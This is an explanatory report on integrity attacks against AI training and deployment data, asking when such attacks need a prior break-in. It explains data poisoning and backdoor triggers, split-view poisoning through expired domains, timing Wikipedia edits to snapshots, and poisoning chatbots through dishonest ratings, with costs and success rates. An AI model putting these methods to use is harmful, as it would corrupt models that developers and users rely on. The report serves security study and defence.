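# Integrity attacks on AI training and deployment data, and when they depend on prior intrusion

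## What are integrity attacks on AI data?

An integrity attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an unauthorised or deceptive change to the system's data, model or settings that alters how it behaves. The attacker may want a specific behaviour, such as a coding assistant that writes insecure code for one customer, or may only want the system to work worse. Much of a modern system's data comes from sources its developer does not control, including public web pages, shared code projects and other companies' models, so an attacker can make the change outside the developer's own computers.

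The word integrity comes from information security, where practitioners sort harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability, the "CIA triad". Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. An attacker breaches it by copying a company's model weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up a model. Integrity means that data and systems stay authentic and uncorrupted, and an attacker breaches it by planting a hidden behaviour in a model. Availability means that a service runs when people need it, and an attacker can breach it by flooding a data centre with traffic until users get no answer. These examples follow *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), which argues that integrity gets too little attention from government and industry. Companies already work to prevent outages because they immediately lose revenue, and there is at least a published framework for defending against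 weight theft.

Sources classify some of these attacks differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US standards agency NIST, classifies corrupting training data as an availability attack when it degrades a whole model, because users lose a working service. Banerjee and Aarne classify the same case as an integrity attack and call it sabotage, as opposed to subversion, where the model itself advances the attacker's interests. The attacker does the same thing under either classification, so a definition based on the attacker's act covers both.

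### Why a trained model is hard to check

In ordinary software, programmers write the instructions, so a reviewer can compare two versions of the code, find the line that changed and ask who changed it. A language model has no such line, because training adjusts its weights until the model reproduces patterns in its data, and a corrupted example becomes one more influence on those weights. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can show that nobody swapped the weights after training, but not that the training data was sound.

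Typical evaluations can miss malicious behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions, which is the threat model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that planted patterns are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data unless the defender makes further assumptions about the attack. The work behind that result proposed a way to find the planted samples by assuming that they create the strongest feature in the dataset. Crude sabotage is easier to catch because it lowers the scores that developers already monitor.

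### One language model, from crawl to daily use

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to trace a model's data from start to finish. One exception is a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents along with their data and code. The largest has 375 billion parameters (weights) and is a convenient example.

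It starts with a web crawl, in which automated programs fetch pages and store their text. The team took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and from two other crawl collections, and added Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site StackExchange, scientific papers, patents and more. Both the original page and the archive's stored copy can be altered. The archive's operator controls the stored copy, while a site's owner can change the page, as can Wikipedia editors and forum members on those sites. Strangers can also add text to pages that have comment sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot and detected comment sections on 3.4% of them.

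Next, developers filter out much of the data. For *Olmo 3* (2025), another open model, the developers began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Simple rules, such as checks on web addresses, removed 76% of the pool, and a language filter removed a further 2.5%. The K2 developers graded 7.75 billion web documents with three automatic quality classifiers and used the highest of the three grades, so a page needed a good mark from only one classifier to reach the top tier. Data engineers at the developer can change the rules, blocklists and thresholds, while outside groups supply some of the classifiers. No one reads all the documents, but the K2 team found many faults in its pipeline by looking at random samples.

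In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word. The 375-billion-parameter model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion tokens in the model family's corpus are synthetic, meaning they were written by other developers' models, including Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. Some of these texts draw on web documents from the team's own corpus, so a page can enter training both in its original form and as a paraphrase. The developer's engineers can write to the assembled dataset directly, while the publishers of outside datasets and the makers of the text-generating models influence it indirectly, as part of the developer's supply chain. After pre-training comes a shorter round of training on more carefully chosen data.

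Post-training then shapes behaviour with smaller, selected datasets and automatically graded tasks. For coding, the K2 developers turned pull requests (proposed changes to shared projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site) into about 38,000 exercises, each with a program that decides whether the model's attempt earns a reward. Anyone with an account can propose a change to a public project, although its maintainers decide what to accept. The developers left out projects with fewer than six "stars", the site's marks of user approval. They also trained on recordings of other companies' models doing office work. An attacker could alter the exercises, the grading programs or the recordings. Elsewhere the sources are more varied. The survey questions in *What Carries Forward?* (2026) list licensed data, human annotation and data from a developer's own products among the usual ways to acquire data.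 Contractors, paid raters and ordinary users can therefore also write something a model will learn from.

Developers release an open model by uploading its files. The K2 weights are on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, along with intermediate versions and compressed builds. Whoever holds the publishing account can replace the weights, and in principle the platform's administrators can too. Anyone else can download the files and post an altered copy under another name. A company that keeps its weights private serves the model from its own infrastructure, where normally only its staff and its hosting provider's staff have write access.

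The last kind of data is deployment data, which the model receives in daily use. A business that builds an assistant on the model writes a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each user's message. It may also add a retrieval index (the documents the assistant searches), stored memory, and a configuration that sets which tools the assistant can use. Administrators write the prompt and configuration, employees edit the documents, and users add to the memory by talking to the assistant. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, so an altered document can change what the assistant does as well as the facts it reports. Conversations and thumbs-up ratings sometimes go back to the developer as training data.

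### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers in a spam filter

The basic attacks are easier to see in a much smaller system, such as a mail provider's spam filter that learns from users' reports. The filter divides each phrase's frequency in mail marked safe by its frequency in mail marked as spam, and it judges a new message by multiplying the ratios of its phrases. Suppose the training set holds 10,000 messages of each kind, and "blue orchid invoice" occurs once among the safe messages and once among the spam. Its ratio is 1, so the phrase has no influence.

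An attacker now opens some accounts, sends them 499 harmless messages containing the phrase, and marks every one safe. The phrase now appears in 500 of 10,499 safe messages, or 4.8%, against 0.01% of spam, so its ratio rises to about 476. If the other words in a later scam message make it 100 times more likely to be spam than safe, adding the phrase makes the filter rate it nearly five times more likely to be safe than spam.

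This is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker chose. The result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, in this case the phrase "blue orchid invoice". Mail without the phrase gets almost the same treatment as before, so the provider would probably see nothing wrong in its routine tests. Model poisoning achieves the same result by changing the model directly. Here the attacker would leave the mail alone and change the stored ratio from 1 to 476.

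Some poisoning attacks don't use a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 research attack that poisoned a spam filter with spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter came to associate those words with spam and blocked legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues also report real attempts around 2016, in which attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's filter so that later malicious mail would get through.

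In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase, a formatting habit or a whole context. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that inserts exploitable bugs only where the surrounding code follows American comment conventions. Ordinary programmers would supply this trigger without knowing it, whereas the spammer has to type the orchid phrase into each message. The hidden behaviour can be an action as well as text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) concerns backdoors that make an agent, a model able to operate software, do something harmful.

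### Evasion and accidental errors

In evasion, the attacker crafts an input that the system handles wrongly, without changing anything stored. In *Hacking AI*, Lohn (2020) took a photograph of a university building that a common image classifier labelled a castle with 85.8% confidence. After Lohn made a series of alterations too slight for people to notice easily, the unchanged classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. Spammers do something similar when they misspell telltale words to get past a filter.

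Lohn also gives a case of poisoning that resembles evasion. An attacker who plans to release malware first distributes a harmless program that resembles it, so that an antivirus product that learns from new samples comes to treat such code as safe. This is poisoning because it changes the product for everyone who uses it, whereas disguising the malware itself would be evasion. NIST classifies both as integrity violations because both produce wrong outputs, but only poisoning changes the system's data, model or settings. A useful test is whether the attack leaves the system altered for the next input. An instruction typed into a chatbot meets this test if the chatbot saves it to memory, but not if it is discarded when the session ends.

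Accidental errors can alter a system as thoroughly as an attack can. *K2-Horizon* left most of its synthetic text unverified, on the argument that a slip such as "2+2=5" is one mislabelled token among thousands of good ones. That argument is reasonable for scattered mistakes but less reassuring for mistakes that repeat the same error, as happened in the same project. In 2.3 million recordings of an agent working on code, the project folder was always named "/workspace", and the trained model kept looking for that folder when the code was somewhere else. Tasks that did not state the location took twice as many commands, and the pass rate fell by 40%. This was a data error and not an attack, because nobody intended it. An investigator could not have told that from the model's behaviour alone and would have needed to know where the recordings came from and who made them.

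### Intrusion, insiders and legitimate write access

Attackers can reach the data in different ways. An intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system, for example with a stolen password or through a software flaw. An insider already has legitimate access and misuses it, which is not an intrusion even if the damage is identical. Banerjee and Aarne mention employees recruited by foreign intelligence services, people with personal grievances, and executives senior enough to override security controls.

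Legitimate write access is permission to add or change data that an AI system later takes in. It may come from owning a website, having an account or finding a comment box that is open to the public. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, January 2026) describes a campaign that gives website owners links to faulty code to hide in their pages, where AI companies' crawlers will collect it. Owners who take part are editing their own sites, so they don't break into anything, but they deceive the crawler's operator in order to damage a model, which makes this an attempted integrity attack. It was unclear at the time how many sites would take part and whether developers could filter out the material.

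One borderline case is the attacker Graf and colleagues consider, who posts comments in bulk with browser-automation software. This may well break a website's rules, but the software fills in the same form as any visitor and gains no further access to the site, so the attack is better described as abuse of legitimate write access than as intrusion.

An attacker can also use more than one kind of access. A prior intrusion is one that takes place before the attacker corrupts the data and makes the corruption possible or more effective. In a hypothetical attack that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, intelligence operatives steal the credentials of engineers at an AI company and study its data filters. They use what they learn to write code designed to pass those filters, then post it in public repositories, which requires only an ordinary account.

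## Must an attacker break in first?

In the hypothetical attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe, the break-in improved the operatives' odds of getting past the AI company's filters, but they could have posted their code without it. Asking what the intrusion contributes and whose system the attacker enters is clearer than asking whether attackers must break in, because a yes or no would miss cases like this.

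### What an intrusion contributes

An attacker may need to break in to corrupt a model, or breaking in may be only one of several ways to do it. An intrusion can also give the attacker knowledge that improves an attack made from outside, or it can play no part. A spam filter that learns from users' reports can illustrate all four cases.

An outsider who wants to change the filter's stored ratio for "blue orchid invoice" from 1 to 476 has to break into the mail provider's servers, because users can't edit that number. An engineer with permission to edit the file could make the same change without breaking in. Adding 499 misleading messages to the training set doesn't require a break-in either. An attacker could break into the database that holds the messages, but could also open accounts and mark the messages safe.

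Suppose the provider ignores reports from accounts less than a month old. An attacker who breaks in and reads that rule can let accounts age for a month before using them. The attacker gains knowledge from the intrusion, but the poison still arrives through ordinary accounts. An attacker who opens accounts without knowing the rule commits no intrusion. Better server security would stop the attacker who edits the ratio and hinder the one who reads the rule, but it would not affect the one who only opens accounts.

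An attacker may break into the systems of the developer that trains the model, a supplier such as a dataset publisher, or a user such as a company that runs the finished model over its own documents. If someone breaks into a dataset publisher and alters its files, a developer that trains on those files can end up with a corrupted model but find no trace of a break-in on its own network.

### Why Lohn thought a direct break-in unnecessary

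One early answer came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. In December 2020, Lohn wrote that neither poisoning nor evasion requires an attacker to break directly into the machine learning system.

An attacker can poison a model without access to the computers that train or run it if two premises are true. The first is that a model learns whatever patterns it can from its training data and cannot distinguish the ones its developer wanted, so whoever controls some of the data controls some of what the model learns. The second is that developers often use public data that outsiders can alter. The first premise holds for machine learning in general. The second holds for language models trained on web pages, but it may fail for a system that a military trains only on its own recordings.

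The word "directly" matters, because Lohn also lists break-ins among the attacker's methods. Attackers could hack into the victim's servers and change the database, or trick the victim into downloading a malicious data point during an update. They could also break into a company that designs spy drones to find out which model the drones use, without touching a drone. For the military that flies the drones, this would be an intrusion at a supplier, and it would give the attacker information. Lohn's less intrusive alternative to hacking the database is the harmless program that teaches an antivirus product to trust later malware.

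Lohn also describes limits on what an outsider can achieve. Attackers who poison data often have to train their own model to confirm that the poison works, which can take a long time, and getting the poison to the victim is harder in some cases than in others. Causing a specific failure generally takes more information about the target than causing just any failure. Lohn's altered photograph could be made to produce the specific label "triceratops" because an exact copy of the classifier was available. The same photograph would probably fool other classifiers too, but getting them all to label it a triceratops would be harder. An attacker who wants a specific failure therefore has more reason to break in for information than one who only wants to do some damage.

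The view that poisoning needs no break-in dates back to at least 2019. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) asked whether each of eleven kinds of attack violates the traditional technological notion of access or authorisation. They answered no for poisoning, but yes for tampering with a model that other people download and for a provider hiding a backdoor in a model it trains for a customer. Hershkovitz (2026) likewise writes in *Data Poisoning Primer* that a successful operation does not always require breaching a classified system.

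One of their examples of poisoning is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. An attacker only had to be a Twitter user. Their other example is an experiment on medical data for predicting doses of warfarin, an anticoagulant drug. Researchers added malicious records at a rate of 8% and changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. A stranger cannot normally add patient records to a medical dataset, so a real attacker might well need a break-in or an accomplice. Whether intrusion is necessary therefore depends on who can write to the data, rather than on the type of attack.

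Tay was one of the systems that keep learning from what their users enter. Buchanan considered data poisoning an especially serious risk for such systems in *A National Security Research Agenda for Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (CSET, May 2020), and gave recommendation systems and some spam filters as examples. The passage is excerpted by a reader under Schneier on Security's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2020). Every user of these systems can keep adding to the training data, and an attacker whose first attempt fails can try again before the next round of training.

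Buchanan put the weaknesses of machine learning systems and their data in one part of the agenda and the techniques for gaining unauthorised access to computers in another. That is a sensible way to divide research, but an attacker may use one to help with the other.

### When Hoffman expects attackers to intrude early

A month after Lohn's paper, *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that attackers may need to intrude deep into a target's network well before an attack to defeat a machine learning defence. These defences are systems that detect malware or an intruder's activity, and more speculative ones that would rearrange a network automatically during an attack.

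The premise is that an attacker must know a specific flaw in such a system to deceive it reliably. Attackers usually find flaws by studying public information, buying the product or sending it many test inputs. None of these works well against a system that a state keeps to itself, where repeated probing could alert the defenders. The attacker's best remaining chance may be to break in during development and either copy the training data or the model, or sabotage the training so that the finished system has a flaw the attacker already knows.

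Hoffman supports the premise about flaws with a case from 2019. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found that Cylance's antivirus product strongly associated certain sequences of characters with harmless files. When they attached those characters to 384 malicious files, the product classified 84% of them as benign. Cylance disputed calling the flaw a "universal bypass" and said it had fixed the problem soon afterwards. The case shows how useful a specific flaw can be to an attacker, but the researchers worked from publicly accessible information and did not have to break in. Hoffman argues that a state's closed system would not give attackers this opportunity.

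For sabotage, Hoffman cites an experiment in which researchers tampered with 1% of a malware classifier's training data so that it would pass malicious files with a chosen set of features, which it did 97% of the time. The experiment shows what an attacker can do once they can change the data, but gaining that access is the hard part with a protected system. Hoffman suggests that an attacker could go through a supplier. Developers often adapt existing models to their own tasks, so an attacker who compromises an open-source project, a code repository or a contractor could plant a backdoor that later reaches a more tightly controlled system.

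The weakest step in Hoffman's argument is the claim that attackers have few options without breaking in. An attacker who cannot see the target model can build a substitute, design an attack that fools it, and hope that the attack also fools the original. Hoffman accepts this but points out that it depends on how closely the two models resemble each other. Attackers also tend to choose the easiest method, and may steal someone's password instead of attacking the machine learning system. The argument supports Hoffman's claim that attackers "may need" to intrude, but probably nothing stronger.

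The two papers are compatible because they consider different targets. Lohn mostly considers systems that take in outside data, or that an attacker can copy or imitate, and says that these attacks do not generally require a direct break-in. Hoffman considers a hidden system that a capable state defends, and says that attacking it may require a break-in.

Hoffman's proposition also covers more than integrity attacks. An attacker who steals a model to design malware that slips past it has breached confidentiality and then carried out an evasion, without changing the model. Only the sabotage of training corrupts anything, and some of the corruption Hoffman describes needs no intrusion. For instance, an attacker could flood a public collection of malware samples with mislabelled ones. Hoffman also recounts a 2015 accusation that a security company had uploaded fake malware samples to VirusTotal,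 where such companies share information, so that competitors' products would block legitimate files.

### Why defenders might break in too

Hoffman's second proposition is that defenders also gain by intruding. A programmer can patch a flaw in ordinary software, but the developer of a machine learning system has to retrain it, and training it to resist one deception can leave it more open to another. Hoffman cites Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who defeated thirteen defences that had appeared to withstand adaptive attackers. If no defence resists everything, a defender has to choose which attacks to prepare for, and it helps to know what a particular adversary is planning.

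A defender can learn an adversary's method by looking inside the adversary's network, or inside a third party's network where the adversary is active. It can then train its system against that method. It may not have to retrain if it learns enough to fix the software vulnerability the adversary meant to use, or to write a signature that recognises the malware. Such fixes are easy to share. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, already publishes what it discovers about adversaries' malware so that companies can protect themselves.

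This kind of intrusion corrupts nothing, but the targeted state may not be able to tell. An intruder found in the network where the state trains a defensive model may be there to gather intelligence, to improve its own defences or to prepare an attack. The state cannot quickly find out whether the intruder has discovered a flaw in the model or planted one.

Hoffman infers a risk of escalation from this, building on the work of Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, two scholars of international conflict. In peacetime, each state's intrusions make the other feel less secure and prompt it to intrude more. Machine learning would give both sides reasons to intrude earlier. In a crisis, a state might discover a months-old intrusion and mistake it for the start of an attack. A state that had tailored an attack to one version of a defence might also feel pressure to use it before the defence changed.

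Hoffman presents this as a possible worst case and states two assumptions without defending them. The first is that machine learning will deliver sophisticated automated cyber defences at scale, at least for leading powers such as the United States and China. The second is that existing research on attacking and defending these systems will still apply to the methods in use by then.

Hoffman also discusses several objections to the inference itself. Cyber operations have rarely provoked a forceful response, and some scholars think their nature limits escalation. Hoffman cites work by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano and by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider for the idea that cyber operations can relieve tension by letting a state respond to a provocation with something milder than military force. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that offensive options take so long to prepare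 that a state cannot produce one on demand to retaliate. If attacks on hidden machine learning systems are slow to develop, that could have a calming effect. Following Healey and Jervis, Hoffman replies that cyber competition has steadily intensified over three decades and that the restraint seen so far may not last.

Hoffman also considers what would happen if the second assumption were wrong. Machine learning security might mature as cryptography did and produce systems that are very hard to fool. Defenders would then have less need to spy on attackers' methods, but attackers who could no longer find flaws in finished systems would have more reason to sabotage them during development. Alternatively, the systems might stay so fragile that attackers could defeat them without an early intrusion, and defenders would badly need advance warning.

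Some incentive to intrude therefore remains in each of these futures, so that part of the argument is fairly robust. The step from more intrusions to war is much less certain. It depends on how governments interpret what they find. Hoffman supports it with scenarios and calls the whole forecast "necessarily speculative".

### From a public page to the developer's network

Lohn and Hoffman disagree mainly about how close an attacker has to get to the developer's own systems, and less about whether intrusion works. The table below lists the main kinds of access, from most distant to closest.

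| Kind of access | How an attacker gets it | What the attacker might change | Is there an intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public writing | Uses an open comment box or their own website | Pages that crawlers collect | No |
| Bought or registered access | Pays for something or opens an account | The contents of a lapsed web domain, or ratings of a chatbot's answers | No |
| Accepted contributor | Wins the approval of a project's maintainers | Code or data in a shared project | No |
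| Compromised supplier | Takes over an outside provider, or is a dishonest one | A dataset, model or software package that the developer downloads | Usually, at the supplier |
| Insider | Already works for the developer, or gets hired | Data, filters or grading programs within their job | No |
| Intruder in the developer's network | Steals credentials or exploits a software flaw | Whatever the stolen account or the flaw gives access to | Yes, at the developer |

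Intrusion is common at suppliers but absent among insiders, who are closer to the model, so there is no point in this order after which every attack involves intrusion. The rows are also not ranked by difficulty. An intelligence service with a stock of undisclosed software flaws, for example, might break into a company's network faster than it could earn the trust of a project's maintainers.

The attacker's control over the result generally increases towards the bottom of the table. Banerjee and Aarne call the poisoning of public data a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker cannot control whether the material survives filtering, gets selected for training or has the intended effect. They say that poisoning pre-training data needs no internal access, while poisoning post-training data does, because most of that data is private. They note an exception for users' ratings. The distinction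 is useful but rough. For example, the K2 developers made coding exercises for post-training out of public pull requests, so a contributor to one of those projects could have influenced the exercises without access to the K2 team's systems.

Other lists of access describe what an attacker can reach but not how the attacker came to reach it. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) distinguishes eleven capabilities, including access to the exact model, the training data, its labels and the system's answers. "Training data access" could belong to an engineer or to a thief with the engineer's password. Both might corrupt the same file, but a company would need different precautions against each.

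### Four cases that are hard to place

If a training dataset points to pages on an expired domain, an attacker can buy the domain and change what later downloads contain without entering anyone's system. Buying an expired domain can also lead to an intrusion. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes how this happens at the Python Package Index, a public repository of Python software packages. When the domain of an account's email address expires, an attacker can buy the domain, request a password reset, receive the email and take over the account.

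Registering the domain is an ordinary purchase, and the intrusion begins when the buyer uses the password reset to enter someone else's account. From then on, the case is one of a compromised supplier. The attack is hard to detect because, as PyPI notes, most of the interactions would look completely legitimate. Between early June and mid-August 2025, PyPI withdrew its verification of more than 1,800 email addresses whose domains were expiring. TechRadar's *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks* traces the first known case to 2022, when an unidentified attacker bought the domain associated with a package called ctx and used it to deliver malware.

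An attack that uses a maintainer's stolen password is easier to classify, although it can look like the work of an accepted contributor. The attacker logs in and publishes an update through the normal procedure, without exploiting any software flaw. This is still an intrusion at the supplier, because the attacker has no permission to use the account. If the maintainer had deliberately published the same malicious update, there would have been no intrusion. An AI developer who installs the package receives identical files either way, and needs evidence from the supplier to tell which happened.

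An attacker needs only an account to rate a chatbot's answers dishonestly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed how a single user without special privileges could change a model for everyone. The attacker writes a prompt that sometimes produces the desired falsehood, then upvotes the answers that contain it and downvotes those that do not. When the developer trains the model on these votes, the falsehood becomes more likely to appear in other people's conversations. The researchers used this method to insert invented facts and false financial news, and to make a model more likely to write insecure code.

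The method works only if a developer trains on users' reactions, which at least one has tried. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes using "love" reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot to train a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. The researchers did no major filtering and left adversarial examples in the data. Only about one message in a thousand received a reaction, so a person who reacted to every message would have had far more influence than an ordinary user. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, would have offset some of that influence.

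A dishonest rater may break the law without intruding on a system. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) examined poisoning through user feedback under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. One part of the act prohibits access that exceeds a person's authorisation, but courts disagreed about what that meant. A poisoner does not violate it under the narrow interpretation, because feedback bypasses no technical barrier, but might under the broad one by breaching the service's terms. A separate part prohibits intentional damage to a computer, including harm to the integrity of a system, and Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues concluded that poisoning very likely counts. They found that liability was unlikely for evasion, which leaves the system unchanged.

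The Supreme Court took up the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States*, which concerned a police officer who searched a police database for information to sell. According to North Dakota Courts' *U.S. Supreme Court opinion* (2021), the Court ruled that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or databases. In ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr describes this as a question of whether a gate is up or down.

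The same test helps with employees who exceed their authority. An engineer whose job includes editing training data, and who adds poisoned examples to it, has gone through an open gate, so this is an insider attack without intrusion. An engineer who uses a colleague's login to reach a dataset closed to their own team has passed a closed gate and is also an intruder. The case is less clear when the engineer's account can open the dataset but company policy forbids them to use it, because the Court did not decide whether only technical limits count as gates. For tracing how an attack happened, "insider misuse" is the better label, since the company's own system gave the engineer access.

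As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested how the act applies to employees who subvert a model through legitimate access. Executives are the extreme case because they can override controls and present unusual access as a business need. A chief executive could therefore corrupt a model without ever being denied access.

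## How is public training data poisoned without a break-in?

An attacker who only writes on the public web cannot control whether a crawler collects the text, whether the text survives filtering, or whether it has the intended effect. Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time, so a striking result for one step usually depends on the assumption that the attacker has already succeeded at the others.

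### Split-view poisoning

Earlier studies mostly assumed that an attacker could alter some training data and examined what would follow. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to guarantee that a dataset will include the attacker's material.

Split-view poisoning works against datasets that are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, which developers use to train models that connect pictures with words, has about 408 million entries, each with a caption and the address of a picture. Such datasets usually leave out the pictures because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so each user has to download them from the original websites, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list. If the picture at an address changes in the meantime, the developer trains on something the maintainers never saw.

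An attacker can cause such a change by buying an expired domain and putting any picture at the old addresses. The attacker can't edit the captions because they are part of the list, but can choose domains whose captions suit the purpose.

In 2022 Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets of this kind. They found that 0.71% of LAION-400M's pictures were on expired domains. They also found that, at July 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of the dataset, which is about 40,800 of its 408 million pictures, or 680 per dollar. The price is low because one domain can host many pictures and an attacker can start with the domains that offer the most pictures per dollar.

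Buying a domain affects only developers who download its pictures afterwards. To estimate how many do, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error so that nobody received a false picture. They counted at least ten downloads of LAION-400M a month, and more than 800 downloads of all ten datasets in six months. Even a new dataset can include domains that are already for sale. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000.

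Carlini and colleagues then tested whether so few pictures could change a model. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they found 1,000 entries whose captions contained a given label, such as "apple", and replaced all their pictures with the same unrelated one. They did this for ten labels. The model trained on this copy gave the attacker's label to the chosen picture in 60% of cases. A similar substitution made a safety filter flag harmless pictures as unsafe in 90% of cases. Each target required changing about 0.00025% of the dataset, far less than $60 would buy. But the captions have to contain the right words, so the researchers allowed themselves to spend $1,000 on domains to find suitable entries.

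They also looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching for domains that had changed hands and whose pictures had changed. They found one match in an older dataset, a domain owned by a speculator showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M.

Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, have since added file hashes that let downloaders reject altered images. Checking the hashes is optional, and three large datasets released after the paper's first version had none. The $60 figure is therefore the 2023 price of reaching developers who did not check their downloads. The paper's reviewers considered this reliance on unchecked downloads a serious limitation, since the attack exposed no flaw in any standard protection. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked that protection.

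### Frontrunning a Wikipedia snapshot

Language models learn mostly from stored copies of web pages, such as those in the Common Crawl archive. Buying a domain after the archive has copied its pages doesn't change the copy, so the attacker's text must be on the page when the archive copies it. This is harder on Wikipedia, where anyone can edit but other editors usually undo vandalism within minutes.

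Frontrunning, the second method in Carlini and colleagues' paper, relies on predicting when an article will be copied. Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy its live site and instead publishes snapshots, which for the English edition begin on the 1st and 20th of each month. The snapshot software copies articles in order of their identification numbers and takes nearly a day. The starting time is public and the pace hardly varies, so an attacker can estimate when an article will be copied by adding the time it took to reach that article in the last snapshot to the new snapshot's starting time. If the last snapshot took 9 hours and 40 minutes to reach the article and the new one begins at 1:00 a.m., the attacker expects the article to be copied at about 10:40 a.m.

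Wikipedia does not publish when it copied each article, but the researchers estimated this by checking which edits in the public history had made it into the snapshot. They concluded that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour. The edit has to be made before the article is copied, but if it is made too early, it may be reverted first. About 32% of reversions take longer than an hour, and an edit that is still there when the article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page five minutes later.

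From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the median rate was 8.2%. Smaller editions change less between snapshots, which makes the timing easier to predict. Datasets in other languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

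The researchers calculated these figures from past edits because they thought it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia as a test. The figures don't account for the site's limits on rapid editing or its bans on abusive accounts. English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so reaching 6.5% of them would take about 400,000 edits in a day, which Carlini and colleagues did not expect anyone to manage. An attacker with a narrower aim could concentrate on a few hundred neglected articles and repeat any edit that someone undid too soon.

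The effect of poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would depend on how much of a model's training data comes from there. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) puts Wikipedia's share at 4.3% for the open model OLMo. Poisoning 6.5% of that share would poison nearly 0.3% of the whole dataset, about three times the share poisoned in most of the paper's experiments.

### Surviving the filters

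Most outsiders would use neither method and would instead publish pages or comments and wait for a crawler. Their text then has to get through the developer's filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) measured how often this happens for pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The study traced archived maze pages into FineWeb, a public pre-training dataset made from Common Crawl, and found that FineWeb's filters keep 3.0% of them. Two of the crawls behind FineWeb had captured 36 maze pages, so about one should have survived, and a search of more than 443 million documents found exactly one.

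At that rate, to get 250 documents into the final dataset, an attacker would need a crawler to collect about 8,300. But maze pages are meant to waste a crawler's time and often read badly. Text that resembles an ordinary document should pass more often, and in the same study poisoned documents from published attacks passed the filters about as often as clean text of the same kind. The filters measure style and surface quality, and cannot determine whether a well-written page is true or why someone wrote it.

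Zhang and colleagues expected that poison in plain English, such as a false product comparison, would pass most filters, while random characters might fail a test for improbable text and harmful instructions might fail a test for toxicity. This is a problem for the attacker, because random characters are also the easiest thing to teach a model. An attacker who has to guess how a company's private filters work may lose most of the poison without finding out, so the operatives in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario first broke in to study the filters.

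### Why 250 documents were enough

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. An attacker who needs 0.1% of the data would have to supply 260 million tokens for a model that trains on 260 billion. For the largest K2 model, which trained on 15.1 trillion, the attacker would need 15.1 billion tokens, or about nine million documents of 1,680 tokens each.

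In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere challenged this view in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, except for some of the smaller models, which they also trained on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

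Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a short trigger string, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how improbable the text is, with and without the trigger. They considered an increase of more than 50 a successful attack.

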